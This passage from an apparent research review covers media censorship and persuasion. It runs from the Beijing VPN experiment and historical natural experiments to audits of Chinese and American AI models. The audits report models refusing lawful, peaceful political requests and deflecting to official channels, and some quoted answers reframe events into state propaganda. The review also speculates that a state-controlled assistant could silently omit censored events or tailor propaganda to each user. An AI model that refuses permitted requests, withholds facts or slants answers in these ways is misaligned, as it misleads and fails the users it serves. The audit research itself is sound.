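The table compares the three treatment groups with students who received nothing, using the final survey of April 2017. Effects are in standard deviations, with margins of error of up to 0.2. Positive numbers mean that students became more like those who were using a VPN before the experiment.

| Outcome | Encouragement only | Free access only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
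| Use of media and beliefs about it | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Economic beliefs | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Political attitudes | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Behaviour and plans | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Out of seven questions about recent censored events, students who received both access and encouragement answered an average of 0.9 more correctly, but they did no better on news that Chinese media had covered. Their trust in the central government fell by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9 percent in 2017, while the others expected 6.8 percent. The researchers paid for accurate forecasts, which gave students a reason to report their real opinions.

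Their new beliefs were not always more accurate. They became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts for American growth moved further from the previous year's actual figure.

The effect on political attitudes, 0.85 SD, is more than twice that of the single overt conversation in the eight-week chatbot experiment (0.36 SD), and it was still there a year after the encouragement ended. The comparison is rough because the 0.85 combines many survey questions, which averages out random noise and makes the same change in opinion look larger in standard deviations. The estimated effect of free access alone is 0.16 SD. The true effect may be zero, but it could also be several times the 0.034 SD from eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot.

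Chen and Yang also ranked everyone in the study on all outcomes combined. The median student who received both access and encouragement rose from the 47th to the 56th percentile, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around censorship. (The 2018 draft has the 55th.) This rise looks modest beside the effects in the table, probably in part because these students made up over a third of the people in the ranking, which limits how many places they could gain by rising together.

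Students who had viewed the government more favourably changed more than those who were already critical, although the critics had less room to move on the survey's scales. The effects were also larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not members of the Communist Party.

#### Whether the answers were honest

Reading foreign news might only have made students feel safer about expressing criticism they already held. Chen and Yang used a list experiment at the start of the study to check whether students were hiding their views, which is called preference falsification. It suggested that 69.7 percent of students did not completely trust the central government, compared with 68.9 percent who said so when asked directly. The margin of error on this difference is about 8 points, so the result rules out widespread falsification but not a modest amount.

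By the six-month survey, students who had received both access and encouragement were slightly more afraid to criticise the government in public, perhaps because they had read about what happened to people who did. This makes it hard to attribute their more critical answers to feeling safe.

### What reached the roommates

Students lived four to a room, so Chen and Yang could measure how much informed students passed on to their roommates. On average, having a roommate who had learned about a sensitive event from foreign news made a student about 12 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

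The researchers suggest several reasons why informed students passed so little on to their roommates. A student who has never heard of an event can't ask about it, so the informed roommate has to raise the subject, which may feel risky. Informed students also wrongly assumed that others knew as much as they did. But the rate might have been low even without fear of politics, since a study of politically neutral information among Harvard students found a similar rate, 10.3 percent.

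According to the coordination models, a student who thinks everyone has read about a scandal should be more willing to join a demonstration. The informed students reported no more protest activity than the others, but few students protested at all.

### Why censorship could survive wide access

To see what would happen if every student had a VPN, Chen and Yang combined their estimates in a simulation of 10,000 students in 2,500 rooms. They used a quiz question about the Panama Papers with two possible answers.

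A student who neither read foreign news nor had a roommate who did had a 56 percent chance of answering correctly. Reading foreign news raised this to 89 percent. If she did not read it but one roommate did, that roommate had an 89 percent chance of knowing the answer and a 24.5 percent chance of passing it on. This added 0.89 × 0.245, or about 22 points, for a total of 78 percent. With two such roommates, the model predicted 95 percent. The actual figure was 92 percent among students with two or more, whom the researchers had not used to estimate the model.

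The table shows the results for the whole student body. A student who knows nothing can guess correctly half the time, so the last column estimates how many students actually knew the answer.

| Scenario | Actively read foreign news | Answer correctly | Know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 21.0 percent | 65 percent | 30 percent |
| Free access for all | 23.5 percent | 68 percent | 36 percent |
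| Free access and encouragement for all | 71.7 percent | 98 percent | 96 percent |
| The same, but students then pay for access | 57.7 percent | over 90 percent | over 80 percent |

Free access for all would achieve little because it would turn only about 3 percent of the remaining students into readers. Roommates could not make up for this, since each reader informed few others. Existing VPN users also tended to live together, so much of what they passed on went to people who could read it themselves. Chen and Yang conclude that the Chinese government can tolerate holes in the firewall, and that doing so avoids harming businesses that need foreign websites.

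The simulation also suggests that censorship would be fragile if something raised demand, but some of the assumptions behind that result are optimistic. The third scenario assumes that encouragement turns about 64 percent of non-users into regular readers, but only 45.5 percent of the students who got both access and encouragement remained active VPN users. The fourth scenario relies on what students said they would buy. If only the 23 percent who actually paid had kept reading, about 39 percent of all students would be readers, and the share answering correctly would be between 68 and 90 percent.

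The Panama Papers were also the easiest of the 11 events the researchers tested. The selection of Carrie Lam as Hong Kong's chief executive was more typical. Even among students who had access to foreign news and at least two roommates who read it, only half correctly answered the question about her selection.

Both results assume that nobody else reacts. If millions of people began to read foreign news, the government might block VPNs more effectively. Talking about censored stories might also become normal, which would spread them faster than in the simulation.

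### Elite students and untested actions

More than four fifths of the participants attended one of China's top universities, which had a liberal reputation. Such students matter politically because they have often led protest movements. But they may be more curious about foreign news than other citizens, and they have more to lose if the system changes. The experiment covered one city and two unusually eventful years. A quarter of the students had dropped out by the end, at similar rates in every group.

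China's cybersecurity law took effect in June 2017, after the experiment ended, and Apple removed unregistered VPNs from its Chinese app store that summer. Students who were not afraid to read the *New York Times* in 2016 might be more cautious now.

The experiment mostly measured opinions and plans, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in a regime's stability. Students who received both access and encouragement talked about politics more than the others did. They were also more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, by 13.5 percentage points over the other students' 21.1 percent. They were no more likely to protest or to vote in local elections. If uncensored news leads critical students to emigrate, the country could even lose some of the people most likely to organise opposition.

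Chen and Yang's replication data (2019) are public, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Repeating it would be difficult, since political pressure forced the researchers to stop recruiting early at the second university. A later study in China, *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, comes closer to measuring action. Videos criticising a proposed security law raised the share of people willing to send the government critical feedback by 6.6 percentage points, from about 11 percent, while nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8 points. But the experimenters chose what people watched, so the study measures how censored arguments affect people who hear them, not whether people would look for them.

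### What an assistant might change

The students had no AI assistants, so any conclusion about assistants is an inference from how the students used the web. The most obvious benefit of an uncensored assistant is that it makes information easier to find, since it can locate a foreign-language report, translate it and explain the background in seconds. But the experiment suggests that effort was not the main obstacle. The VPN was free and easy to use, and the *New York Times* had a free Chinese edition. Students who were given only access could also use an uncensored Google, yet they learned little about censored events. An assistant that only answers users' questions might do no better.

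When Chen and Yang (2016) registered the experiment in *Consequences of Media Censorship*, they asked how people learn things "that they do not know they do not know". An assistant could help by raising a fact the user didn't ask about. For example, someone who wanted advice on a water filter could learn how much of China's underground water was polluted. This would be more like the quizzes than the newsletters, because it would give her the information itself instead of telling her where to find it. If she found it useful, she might start asking about other things her newspapers leave out.

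If such an assistant informed half of the students who did not already read foreign news, and did so as effectively as reading it would, about 60 percent of all students would be informed directly. In the simulation, over 90 percent of students answered the Panama Papers question correctly when the share informed directly was in that range. But a sentence in an answer about water filters may teach less than a news article.

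The assistant might also help information spread between roommates. A student who hears her roommate mention the Panama Papers could ask the assistant about them in private, without revealing her ignorance or making her roommate explain a risky subject.

All of this depends on people choosing an uncensored assistant. Most would probably choose one for help with homework or work, just as the students used their VPNs mainly for search, videos and social media. If a domestic assistant helped with those tasks equally well, few would have a reason to look for a foreign one, even if their government did not block it.

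A state-controlled assistant could take advantage of this low demand without arguing for the government or saying anything false. It could give good answers to questions about filters, exams and recipes and never mention a censored event. Users who had never heard of the event would not notice the omission and would have no reason to try another assistant.

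## Foreign broadcasts, mobile internet and state propaganda as natural experiments

Chen and Yang chose at random which students got a VPN. Such experiments are almost never feasible in authoritarian countries, as Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests* explains, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which an accident of geography or timing determines who receives some information. For example, a ridge may block a television signal from one valley, or a phone company may reach one province two years before the next.

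Accidental differences in reception are useful because people tend to choose media they agree with. If viewers of a foreign channel dislike their government more than other people do, the channel may have changed their minds, or they may have chosen it because they already disliked the government. A ridge blocks the signal regardless of people's political views, so comparing places with and without reception helps separate these explanations.

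Natural experiments can cover millions of people over many years, which no chatbot experiment has done. But they work only if the accident that determined who had access affected people's opinions solely by changing what they saw or heard. For example, if a valley where a ridge blocked the television signal was also poorer, researchers could mistake the effect of poverty for the effect of television.

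### Television as an escape

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district in the south-east. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this gap in coverage to test whether Western television had weakened support for the communist regime, as many scholars believed. They analysed a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from eight districts. An East German research institute had conducted it between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell.

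The table shows the estimated effect of watching West German television, calculated in two ways and measured in points on a scale from 1 to 4. Positive numbers mean more support for the regime.

| Statement | Viewers compared with non-viewers | Estimate based on where people lived |
|---|---|---|
| I am convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | −0.08 | +0.15 |
| I feel closely attached to East Germany | −0.01 | +0.22 |
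| Political power is exercised in ways consistent with my views | −0.01 | +0.16 |

The simple comparison suggests that television made no difference or slightly reduced support, but it is misleading, probably because dissatisfied people were keener to watch. The second estimate avoids this problem by comparing whole districts. Of those who answered the question, about 98 percent in the other districts watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32 percent in Dresden. Any gap in support between the districts therefore came from the two thirds of people whose viewing depended on where they lived, so the researchers divided the gap by roughly that share. For example, a gap of 0.10 points between districts would mean an effect of 0.15 points on those people.

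After adjustment for age, sex and parents' occupations, the estimated effects in the regime's favour rose to between 0.19 and 0.26 points, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. That is a little less than the effect of the single overt conversation in the eight-week chatbot experiment (0.36 SD).

Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, crime and many other respects, and it had voted much like them in 1946, before television. Few people could have moved away to get better reception, because East Germans moved to another county only about once in a lifetime.

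Kern and Hainmueller think West German television helped the East German regime because East Germans watched it mainly for entertainment, which made a dull life more bearable. Access to it raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Viewers also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, though that difference could have been due to chance. If it was real, West German news may have put them off capitalism by showing unemployment and drug abuse. The study measured the net effects of all the programmes, so the news may still have reduced support for the regime.

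Applications to emigrate follow the same pattern. East Germans who applied could lose their jobs, so an application is a more serious sign of discontent than an answer on a questionnaire. Between 1985 and 1988, the Dresden district's counties without West German television averaged 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in those with full or partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

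Some officials reached the same conclusion. When the authorities ordered the town of Weissenberg to take down an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials replied that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. They wanted to keep the dish, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Still, reports like this helped persuade the national leadership to legalise most private dishes in August 1988.

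The survey covered only young people, and older East Germans may have reacted differently. The regime also collapsed within a year of the survey, despite the higher support.

### News about the government

Independent television had the opposite effect in Russia. In 1999, NTV was the country's only national channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared the results of that December's parliamentary election in places with and without NTV's signal. NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

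NTV's viewers were learning about an election they were about to vote in, and the government party was only a few months old, so few people can have had firm views about it. Young East Germans had lived under one party all their lives and watched Western television to escape politics.

Mobile internet offers both news and entertainment. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) examines the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on their phones. It combines coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017.

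Their main method compares changes between regions. Suppose confidence in the government falls from 55 to 50 percent in a region that gets 3G, and from 55 to 53 percent over the same years in a region that does not. They would attribute the extra fall of 3 points to 3G. This would be wrong if phone companies tended to introduce 3G just as people were losing confidence for other reasons, but confidence did not start falling until after 3G arrived.

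In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to 3G over the decade, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 percent. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from none to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6.4 points. Confidence in the local police did not change, perhaps because people can judge the police for themselves. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but little internet, did not reduce approval of the government.

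Guriev and colleagues also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks, especially in poorer countries. This method gave an effect about 2.5 times as large in those countries. Taken literally, it implies that 3G persuaded 115 percent of the people who could be persuaded, which is possible only if each phone owner passed the news on to others. That may well happen in a village with few smartphones, but the smaller estimate is safer.

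#### Censorship and expectations

Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no effect on approval. Where the internet was uncensored, the effect was larger if the government controlled newspapers and television. Governments do not decide at random whether to censor, so this comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the comparison between regions. But it suggests that people lost confidence because of what they could read online, and that this material had the most effect on people with no other independent source.

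It also fits the Beijing experiment only in part. There, giving students free access to an uncensored internet changed little unless somebody also encouraged them to read foreign news. In countries with an uncensored internet, people lost confidence in their governments without any encouragement, probably because friends and strangers were posting political news on the same sites they visited for fun. Most of the Beijing students' friends were still on censored Chinese sites.

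In eight of the least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, the arrival of 3G raised approval of the government. This can happen if citizens judge news against what they expected. If they think officials steal 10 percent of the budget and learn that the true figure is 20 percent, their opinion of the government falls, but if they had expected 30 percent, the same news improves it. News of corruption elsewhere can also make an honest government look better by comparison. The more citizens believe a dictator's propaganda, the more an honest report will disappoint them, so propaganda may make him more vulnerable to outside information.

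Some of what people read was false, and Guriev and colleagues could not measure how much this contributed to the loss of confidence. But they found that real corruption cases raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G, so at least part of the effect came from accurate information.

The loss of confidence also affected elections. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G over the decade reduced ruling parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Among opposition parties, only populists gained. Ruling populist parties also lost votes, so the effect seems to work against whoever is in power.

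Protests can also increase without a fall in support for the government. Guriev and colleagues cite research showing that 2G helped people in Africa organise protests during recessions, even though it did not lower approval of governments in general. Other research they cite found that the Russian social network VK increased both protests and support for the regime. A small group of committed opponents can use a network to coordinate while most of its users become more content.

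### When people believe the state

Radio's effect on Nazi support in Germany reversed soon after control of the broadcasts changed. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse radio reception. When the democratic Weimar government began broadcasting political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the broadcasts. By the election that March, radio was helping the Nazis, and it later helped them recruit party members.

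The effect of Nazi radio also depended on what listeners already believed. Its antisemitic propaganda encouraged people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired where antisemitism had historically been low. A broadcaster sends both audiences the same programme, so gains in one place can come with losses in another.

Schools give a government a captive audience. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new high school politics textbook in different years, always starting with the entering class, so students one year apart in the same province could study different textbooks. For *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared these year groups within each province, adjusting for differences between the same year groups in other provinces.

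The new book raised students' trust in officials and made them see China as more democratic. It also made them more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy, as the government had intended. These attitudes moved by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, several times the estimated effect of eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot, although the students had used the book for three years. The effect was no weaker among those who had left school nearly three years before the survey.

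Two results make it unlikely that students were just repeating what they had learned to write in exams. The book also promoted environmental protection, but students' views on that subject moved slightly in the opposite direction, possibly by chance. The effects were also similar among science students, for whom the politics exam mattered much less.

The textbook influenced students even though everyone knew the state had written it. Some of that influence may have come from facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one, and students who had read the new book were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and for representatives in the People's Congress. Learning something true about village elections can still leave a student with too favourable a view of the whole system.

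Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people converted among those who would not otherwise have held the desired view. The median across their questions was 8 percent. They cite rates of 3 to 8 percent for the American channel Fox News and, for NTV, 8 percent for its message supporting opposition parties and 65 percent for its message against the government party. NTV seems to have turned Russians against a new party far more easily than it won them over to that party's rivals.

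Students who had read the new book bought fewer stocks and bonds, but their political activity did not change detectably. Cantoni and colleagues estimate from a separate survey that the added trust might make people 15 to 20 percent less likely to join a demonstration or refuse to pay taxes. That estimate assumes that trust itself keeps people from protesting, but the survey shows only that the two are correlated.

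#### The messenger

People can choose whether to watch foreign propaganda, and who delivers it seems to matter a great deal. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) tested this in *Foreign influencer operations* with an ordinary randomised experiment. They built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained real videos by pro-China influencers, some contained videos by Chinese state media, and the rest had no political content.

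The influencers made people more favourable towards China, while state media made them less favourable. People who could skip videos watched about as much of each, so the difference did not come from attention. The researchers had expected state media to improve views of China too, because an earlier study in 19 countries had found that watching the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN changed attitudes towards the country. They think the influencers succeeded because of both who they were and what they talked about. The most effective videos were usually about China's advanced economy.

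Influencers are also cheap. Incerti and colleagues estimate that the typical one earns $400 to $800 a month from these videos, so a state may not need to pay them. But they may not persuade everyone. *Authoritarian Persuasion at Home and Abroad* (2026), a study of the sympathetic Westerners who appear in Russian and Chinese propaganda, describes them as only partially effective.

The Americans were judging a foreign government, and the researchers had warned them beforehand that they might see content from it. People may react differently to their own state's broadcaster, as the Chinese students did to their textbook. A student also has years to get used to a textbook and may have heard few arguments against it.

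### Sudden censorship and crises

In late September 2014, during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Millions of people lost an app they used every day, mostly for purposes unrelated to politics. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), used the timing of the block to study how those users responded.

Many Instagram users in China used VPNs to get around the block. By 30 September, four of the country's 50 most popular free apps were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. Lantern's summary of the study reports that 53 percent of active Instagram users, an estimated 8 to 16 million people, kept using it after the block. VPNs also gave them access to other blocked sites, including Twitter. On the day of the block, the number of Twitter users in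 mainland China rose by about 30 percent, and new accounts increased more than sevenfold.

About 80 percent of the first accounts that these newcomers followed were about entertainment or sport. They had not gone looking for politics, but they had joined a site full of it during a protest, and within two days they were discussing Hong Kong as often as established Chinese users of Twitter, according to Lantern.

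Even after the surge, very few Chinese internet users were on Twitter. Lantern puts their share at about 0.026 percent before the block, and a 30 percent rise would bring it to only 0.034 percent. The millions of Instagram users who now had a working VPN may have mattered more, because they could look things up in the next crisis. If they behaved like the Beijing students, most would rarely use the VPN for news until then.

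The Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have used a VPN at any time, but did so only when they lost something they were used to having. Roberts explained in an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that when censorship is obvious, people also learn that the government is hiding something. A government can avoid this by making some information slightly harder to reach, or by burying it under other material, because impatient users will read whatever is easiest to find.

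Quiet methods of censorship probably work less well in a crisis, because people are more willing to make the effort to get around them. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the outbreak led more people to bypass the firewall, and that they then also came across politically sensitive material unrelated to the virus. This may not have reduced their support for the government, because in the spring of 2020 they could read about officials who had silenced doctors in Wuhan, but also about overflowing hospitals in Italy and New York.

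A crisis seems to have changed the effect of West German television too. In the summer and autumn of 1989, thousands of East Germans fled to the West through neighbouring countries while state television tried to suppress the news. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* describes a study that compared weekly ratings of East German programmes with what West German news was reporting. The study concludes that the censorship backfired and increased public disapproval. Western television, which had entertained East Germans for years, now also showed them that their own news programmes were leaving out a widely discussed story.

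This disapproval may not have brought people onto the streets. Kern later argued that access to West German television had not helped the protests of 1989 to spread, according to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). However, people without reception could hear about the protests from relatives or on the radio, so comparing areas with and without West German television might show little difference even if Western coverage had mattered a great deal for the country as a whole.

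### What carries over to an assistant

The Dresden result probably applies to assistants. An assistant that helps people write job applications and deal with forms makes life easier, and people may give some of the credit to the government that allows it. This could happen even with an uncensored foreign assistant, as long as people seldom asked it about politics. A government that banned such an assistant out of fear might lose support, because people would be attached to it, as people in Weissenberg were to their dish.

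Banning a foreign assistant that millions of people relied on for work could also give them a strong reason to install a VPN, as happened with Instagram, and the VPN would open every other blocked site. A government could reduce this risk by acting before the assistant became popular or by making sure a good domestic one was available. Slowing the foreign assistant down might also attract less attention than blocking it.

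The effect of prior beliefs should also carry over to AI assistants, except that an assistant could tailor its message to each user. Nazi radio broadcast one message to everybody and reduced support for the party among listeners who found the message repellent. An assistant could repeat the party's antisemitism to one user and talk about new motorways to another. Tailoring added little to a chatbot's effect in the British experiments, but those experiments did not test whether it prevents a backlash among hostile users, where a broadcaster has most to lose.

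The evidence on sources suggests that a state would do better with a friendly assistant than with one that sounds official. The influencers succeeded where state media failed, and an assistant that people use every day may seem more like an influencer. The textbook result suggests that propaganda can still work at home when it obviously comes from the state, at least with young people who have to study the material for years.

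The effect of 3G is harder to transfer to AI assistants. People received political news on their phones without having to ask for it, through posts and videos that others shared. Guriev and colleagues think that images and video made this news more powerful, because they provoke stronger emotions than text. An assistant mostly answers in writing, and only when asked. An uncensored assistant could therefore reduce support for a government less than uncensored social media did, unless it began to suggest news and videos unprompted.

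During a crisis, people would start asking an assistant questions on their own initiative. In 2014 and 2020, Chinese citizens had to install a new tool before they could find out what was happening, but people who already have an assistant on their phones can ask it why the shops are shut or whether the army is in the capital. If the state controls the assistant, the state has to choose an answer when people are most likely to compare it with what they can see for themselves.

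## Audits of what assistants say under state influence

Researchers can test how a state-controlled assistant answers awkward questions before a crisis happens. In an audit, they put the same questions to several models and score the answers, for example by how often a model refuses or how favourably it describes a government. Audits are cheap and researchers can run them from abroad, so there are now many, mostly about China.

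The choice of score matters because an audit that counts only refusals will miss other ways an assistant can withhold information. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked about China's place in the World Press Freedom Index, which was third from last in 2025. Only DeepSeek refused to answer, apologising and saying that its training did not cover the question. Alibaba's Qwen gave the previous year's ranking but insisted that the government guarantees freedom of expression. Baidu's Ernie called the group behind the index a "Western political instrument disguised as a defender of press freedom".

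### Refusals and false answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from social media posts and Wikipedia pages that the authorities had censored, and from Human Rights Watch reports. They repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

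When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out the key facts altogether. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers did so, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within OpenAI's range, at about 8 percent.

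Some of the bad answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was no official information that he was one. Others avoided the point. One answer about internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall. A few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This may be an ordinary mistake, since models often make up details about people who rarely appear in their training text. But if censorship is why Liu rarely appears there, the state is still partly responsible.

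China requires developers to restrict political content, and Pan and Xu tested whether anything else could explain why Chinese models refuse more political questions than American ones. If the cause were Chinese training text, asking in English should remove most of the gap. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap. If Chinese developers had built weaker or more cautious models, those models should also refuse harmless questions, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models based on a version from before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused least often, but it also came from a university, which might explain the difference equally well. The evidence suggests that the rules caused the refusals but doesn't prove it.

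Refusals can also be clumsy. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. A tourist who gets that reply learns that something is off limits, and such obvious censorship can make people curious.

### Criticising and organising

A high refusal rate doesn't show what a censor fears. Coordination models predict that a regime should worry more about collective action than about complaints, and research on Chinese social media has found that censorship follows this pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' refusals do too.

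The audit used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Half the requests asked for help with organising other people, and half only with expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused when asked in English.

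| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1 percent | 22.9 percent |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Organising other people | 59.7 percent | 15.0 percent |
| Only expressing an opinion | 32.6 percent | 0.5 percent |

Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and referred the user to official channels.

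Among the Chinese models, a request to organise people raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised it by 15. Organising a non-political activity raised it by 8 points. The models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42 percent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone, as the coordination models would predict, because people who gather to support the government still learn how many of them there are and how to gather again.

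However, a 42 percent refusal rate is high for criticism that organises nobody. Human censors in China have often left such criticism online, perhaps because it tells the government about corrupt officials and failing policies. Three of the four Chinese models can usually distinguish it from attempts to organise people. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, these three correctly labelled 95 percent of the plain criticism as not organising anyone. The fourth refused to classify some requests. Developers may find it safer to block too much, because the government can punish them for blocking too little. A ruler loses less information when a model refuses a request than when censors delete the same criticism before anyone reports it to him, because the operator can still keep a record of what the user typed.

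When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by 29 points, but the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about a foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. The models also deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, compared with 2 percent in English, for example by recommending official channels or hedging so heavily that the answer was of little use. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap again, but not back to 62 points. English-language audits are therefore a poor guide to what most Chinese users see.

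American models refused almost nothing except requests to organise people in China. Judging by the figures, they refused about 45 percent of those. A Chinese exile in Toronto who wanted help with a petition in Shanghai could easily be refused, even by an assistant that Beijing does not control.

### Chinese policy in answers about other countries

Rules meant to protect one government can also affect what AI models say about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, describes a test of four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, one of the models, Kimi, soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its "community with a shared future for mankind".

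In English, Chinese official positions displaced a large part of the answer in just under 10 percent of cases. Answers about food, geography and most economic subjects did not have this problem. On the ten worst topics, which included policy towards Taiwan, the rate was 24 percent in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. Kimi's rate rose from 41 percent in English to 83 percent in Mandarin, and DeepSeek's rose from 35 to 75 percent. The rate for Zhipu's GLM was only 8 percent in English but 62 percent in Mandarin, while Qwen's was about 14 percent in both languages. The rate varied with the topic of the question but not with whether the country was friendly to China.

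Taiwan was the exception. The models gave Beijing's position instead of useful information in 81 percent of the English answers about Taiwan, including some answers to questions about cooking.

These numbers are rough because each model got each question only once in each language, and another AI model scored the responses. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosting companies, which may add their own instructions. Someone using Kimi's own app might therefore see different responses.

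A user in Estonia who asks about Estonian human rights and gets a paragraph of Chinese diplomacy is more likely to be baffled than persuaded. Such answers could matter more in China. In Mandarin, 65 percent of the models' answers failed to explain how a country treats its political opposition, compared with 23 percent in English. A Chinese citizen who never asks about her own government might still learn from answers about other countries that opposition parties can be legal, but these omissions make that less likely.

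### Reframing in place of refusal

A user can tell when an assistant refuses to answer, but if it calls a detention camp a vocational training centre, she may take that as an answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for this second kind of response in models that can describe pictures. The researchers tested seven Chinese and two Western models on politically sensitive images and names, in Chinese and English. An AI judge marked whether each of the 21,708 answers was a refusal and, separately, whether it promoted the Chinese government's account.

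Their most striking result comes from four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6 percent | 33.0 percent |

Tracking only refusals would misleadingly suggest that Qwen had become more open. Typical search terms for refusals, such as "I cannot", caught 73 percent of the study's explicit refusals but less than 5 percent of its reframed answers. One reframed answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed national pride.

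Alibaba may not have intended this change. The newer models' answers were about four times as long, which left more room for official phrases. The newer models may also have recognised more of the pictures, and a model can't give the official account of a subject it doesn't recognise. The four models differed in size and design, and all were small free versions. All four also came from one company, so other developers' models may not be changing in the same way.

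Reframing is also difficult to score. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly about which answers were refusals but much less about which promoted the official account. The AI judge missed more than half of the answers that a majority of the experts had flagged, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table. The difference between Chinese and Western models was only half as large when a second AI judge scored the answers. The effect of language was more robust. Both judges found that every model, including the Western ones, promoted the official account more often in Chinese than in English (16 versus 6 percent overall).

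### State media inside American models

Beijing does not regulate the Western models in that study, so something else must explain their lean in Chinese. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the lean comes from the models' training text. They support this with six studies, none of which would be convincing alone.

The researchers first compared about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with two sets of state-coordinated media: newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with at least one of these sets. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions,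 the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models supplied the rest for 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data probably included this material.

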